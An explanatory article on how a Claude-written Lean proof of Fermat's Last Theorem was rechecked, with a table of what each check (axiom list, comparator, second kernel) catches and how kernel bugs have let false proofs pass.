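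These tests help once somebody is suspicious. The Collatz proof attracted attention because it claimed to settle a famous problem, but few people would closely examine a false lemma about a payment program. Even a sensational result is no longer a clear warning sign. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Lean organisation ran the checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof a day later.

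### Rechecking 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair, with help from Richard Taylor. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in eleven days, producing about six billion tokens of text, according to Anthropic. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities.

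Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a formal proof containing 29,511 theorems. Agents reviewed each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several that were false. One false lemma passed its first review because the reviewer had argued for a case without calculating it. A second agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. If the kernel is sound, such errors waste time but can't make the final theorem false, because nobody can complete a proof of a false lemma.

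The platform on which the agents worked checked each theorem separately and took the theorems below it as given. That leaves room for a circle. If A's proof uses B and B's proof uses A, both pass, although neither has a real proof. After the last piece was in place, the team therefore carried out a series of further checks:

1. They recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project, in which a circle is impossible.
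2. They had the build fail if the theorem depended on anything except Lean's three standard axioms. This catches both added axioms and steps left out with "sorry".
3. They ran comparator, which confirmed that the statement matched a separate reference file and put the whole proof through Lean's kernel again.
4. They ran nanoda, which accepted every part of the proof. They had changed it slightly to make it faster, but not its rules for what counts as valid.

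Each check detects different problems:

| Problem | List of axioms | Comparator with Lean's kernel | Up-to-date second kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step left out with "sorry" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if set to allow only standard axioms |
| Statement easier than the intended one | No | Yes | No |
| Kernel fault behind the Collatz proof | No | No | Yes |
| The same fault in every kernel | No | No | No |
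| Wrong statement in the reference file | No | No | No |

A second kernel is very effective against accidental errors. If each of two kernels wrongly accepted one bad proof in 100, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in 10,000. But an attacker can build a proof that exploits a known bug in each kernel, as in the Collatz case. More kernels make this harder if users keep them up to date.

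Independent programmers can also share a misunderstanding. Thomas notes that Lean has no complete mathematical definition beyond what its kernel accepts, so someone writing a new kernel may have to copy the old one's behaviour, including its mistakes. The lean4lean project aims to prove a kernel correct, but it has not yet formalised the kind of nested definition that caused the Collatz fault. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann suggests proof checkers as a target for ARIA's new projects.

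Rechecking a proof of this size also takes a lot of time and computing power. A full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair.

These checks cannot show that the reference file states the intended theorem. If the file had covered only exponents that are multiples of 4, a case Fermat himself proved, every check would still have passed. A reader can check the actual statement by understanding only whole numbers, addition and powers, and the team also derived the version in Lean's mathematical library from its own version. The intermediate results are easier to misread. Several are named after famous theorems but cover only the special cases that the argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

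For software, the reference statement is usually longer, and people also have to run the program. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed a nonsensical few-line proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault outside the kernel, in the function that extracts substrings. A 156-byte file would crash lean-zip even though its theorem could pass all four of the team's checks.
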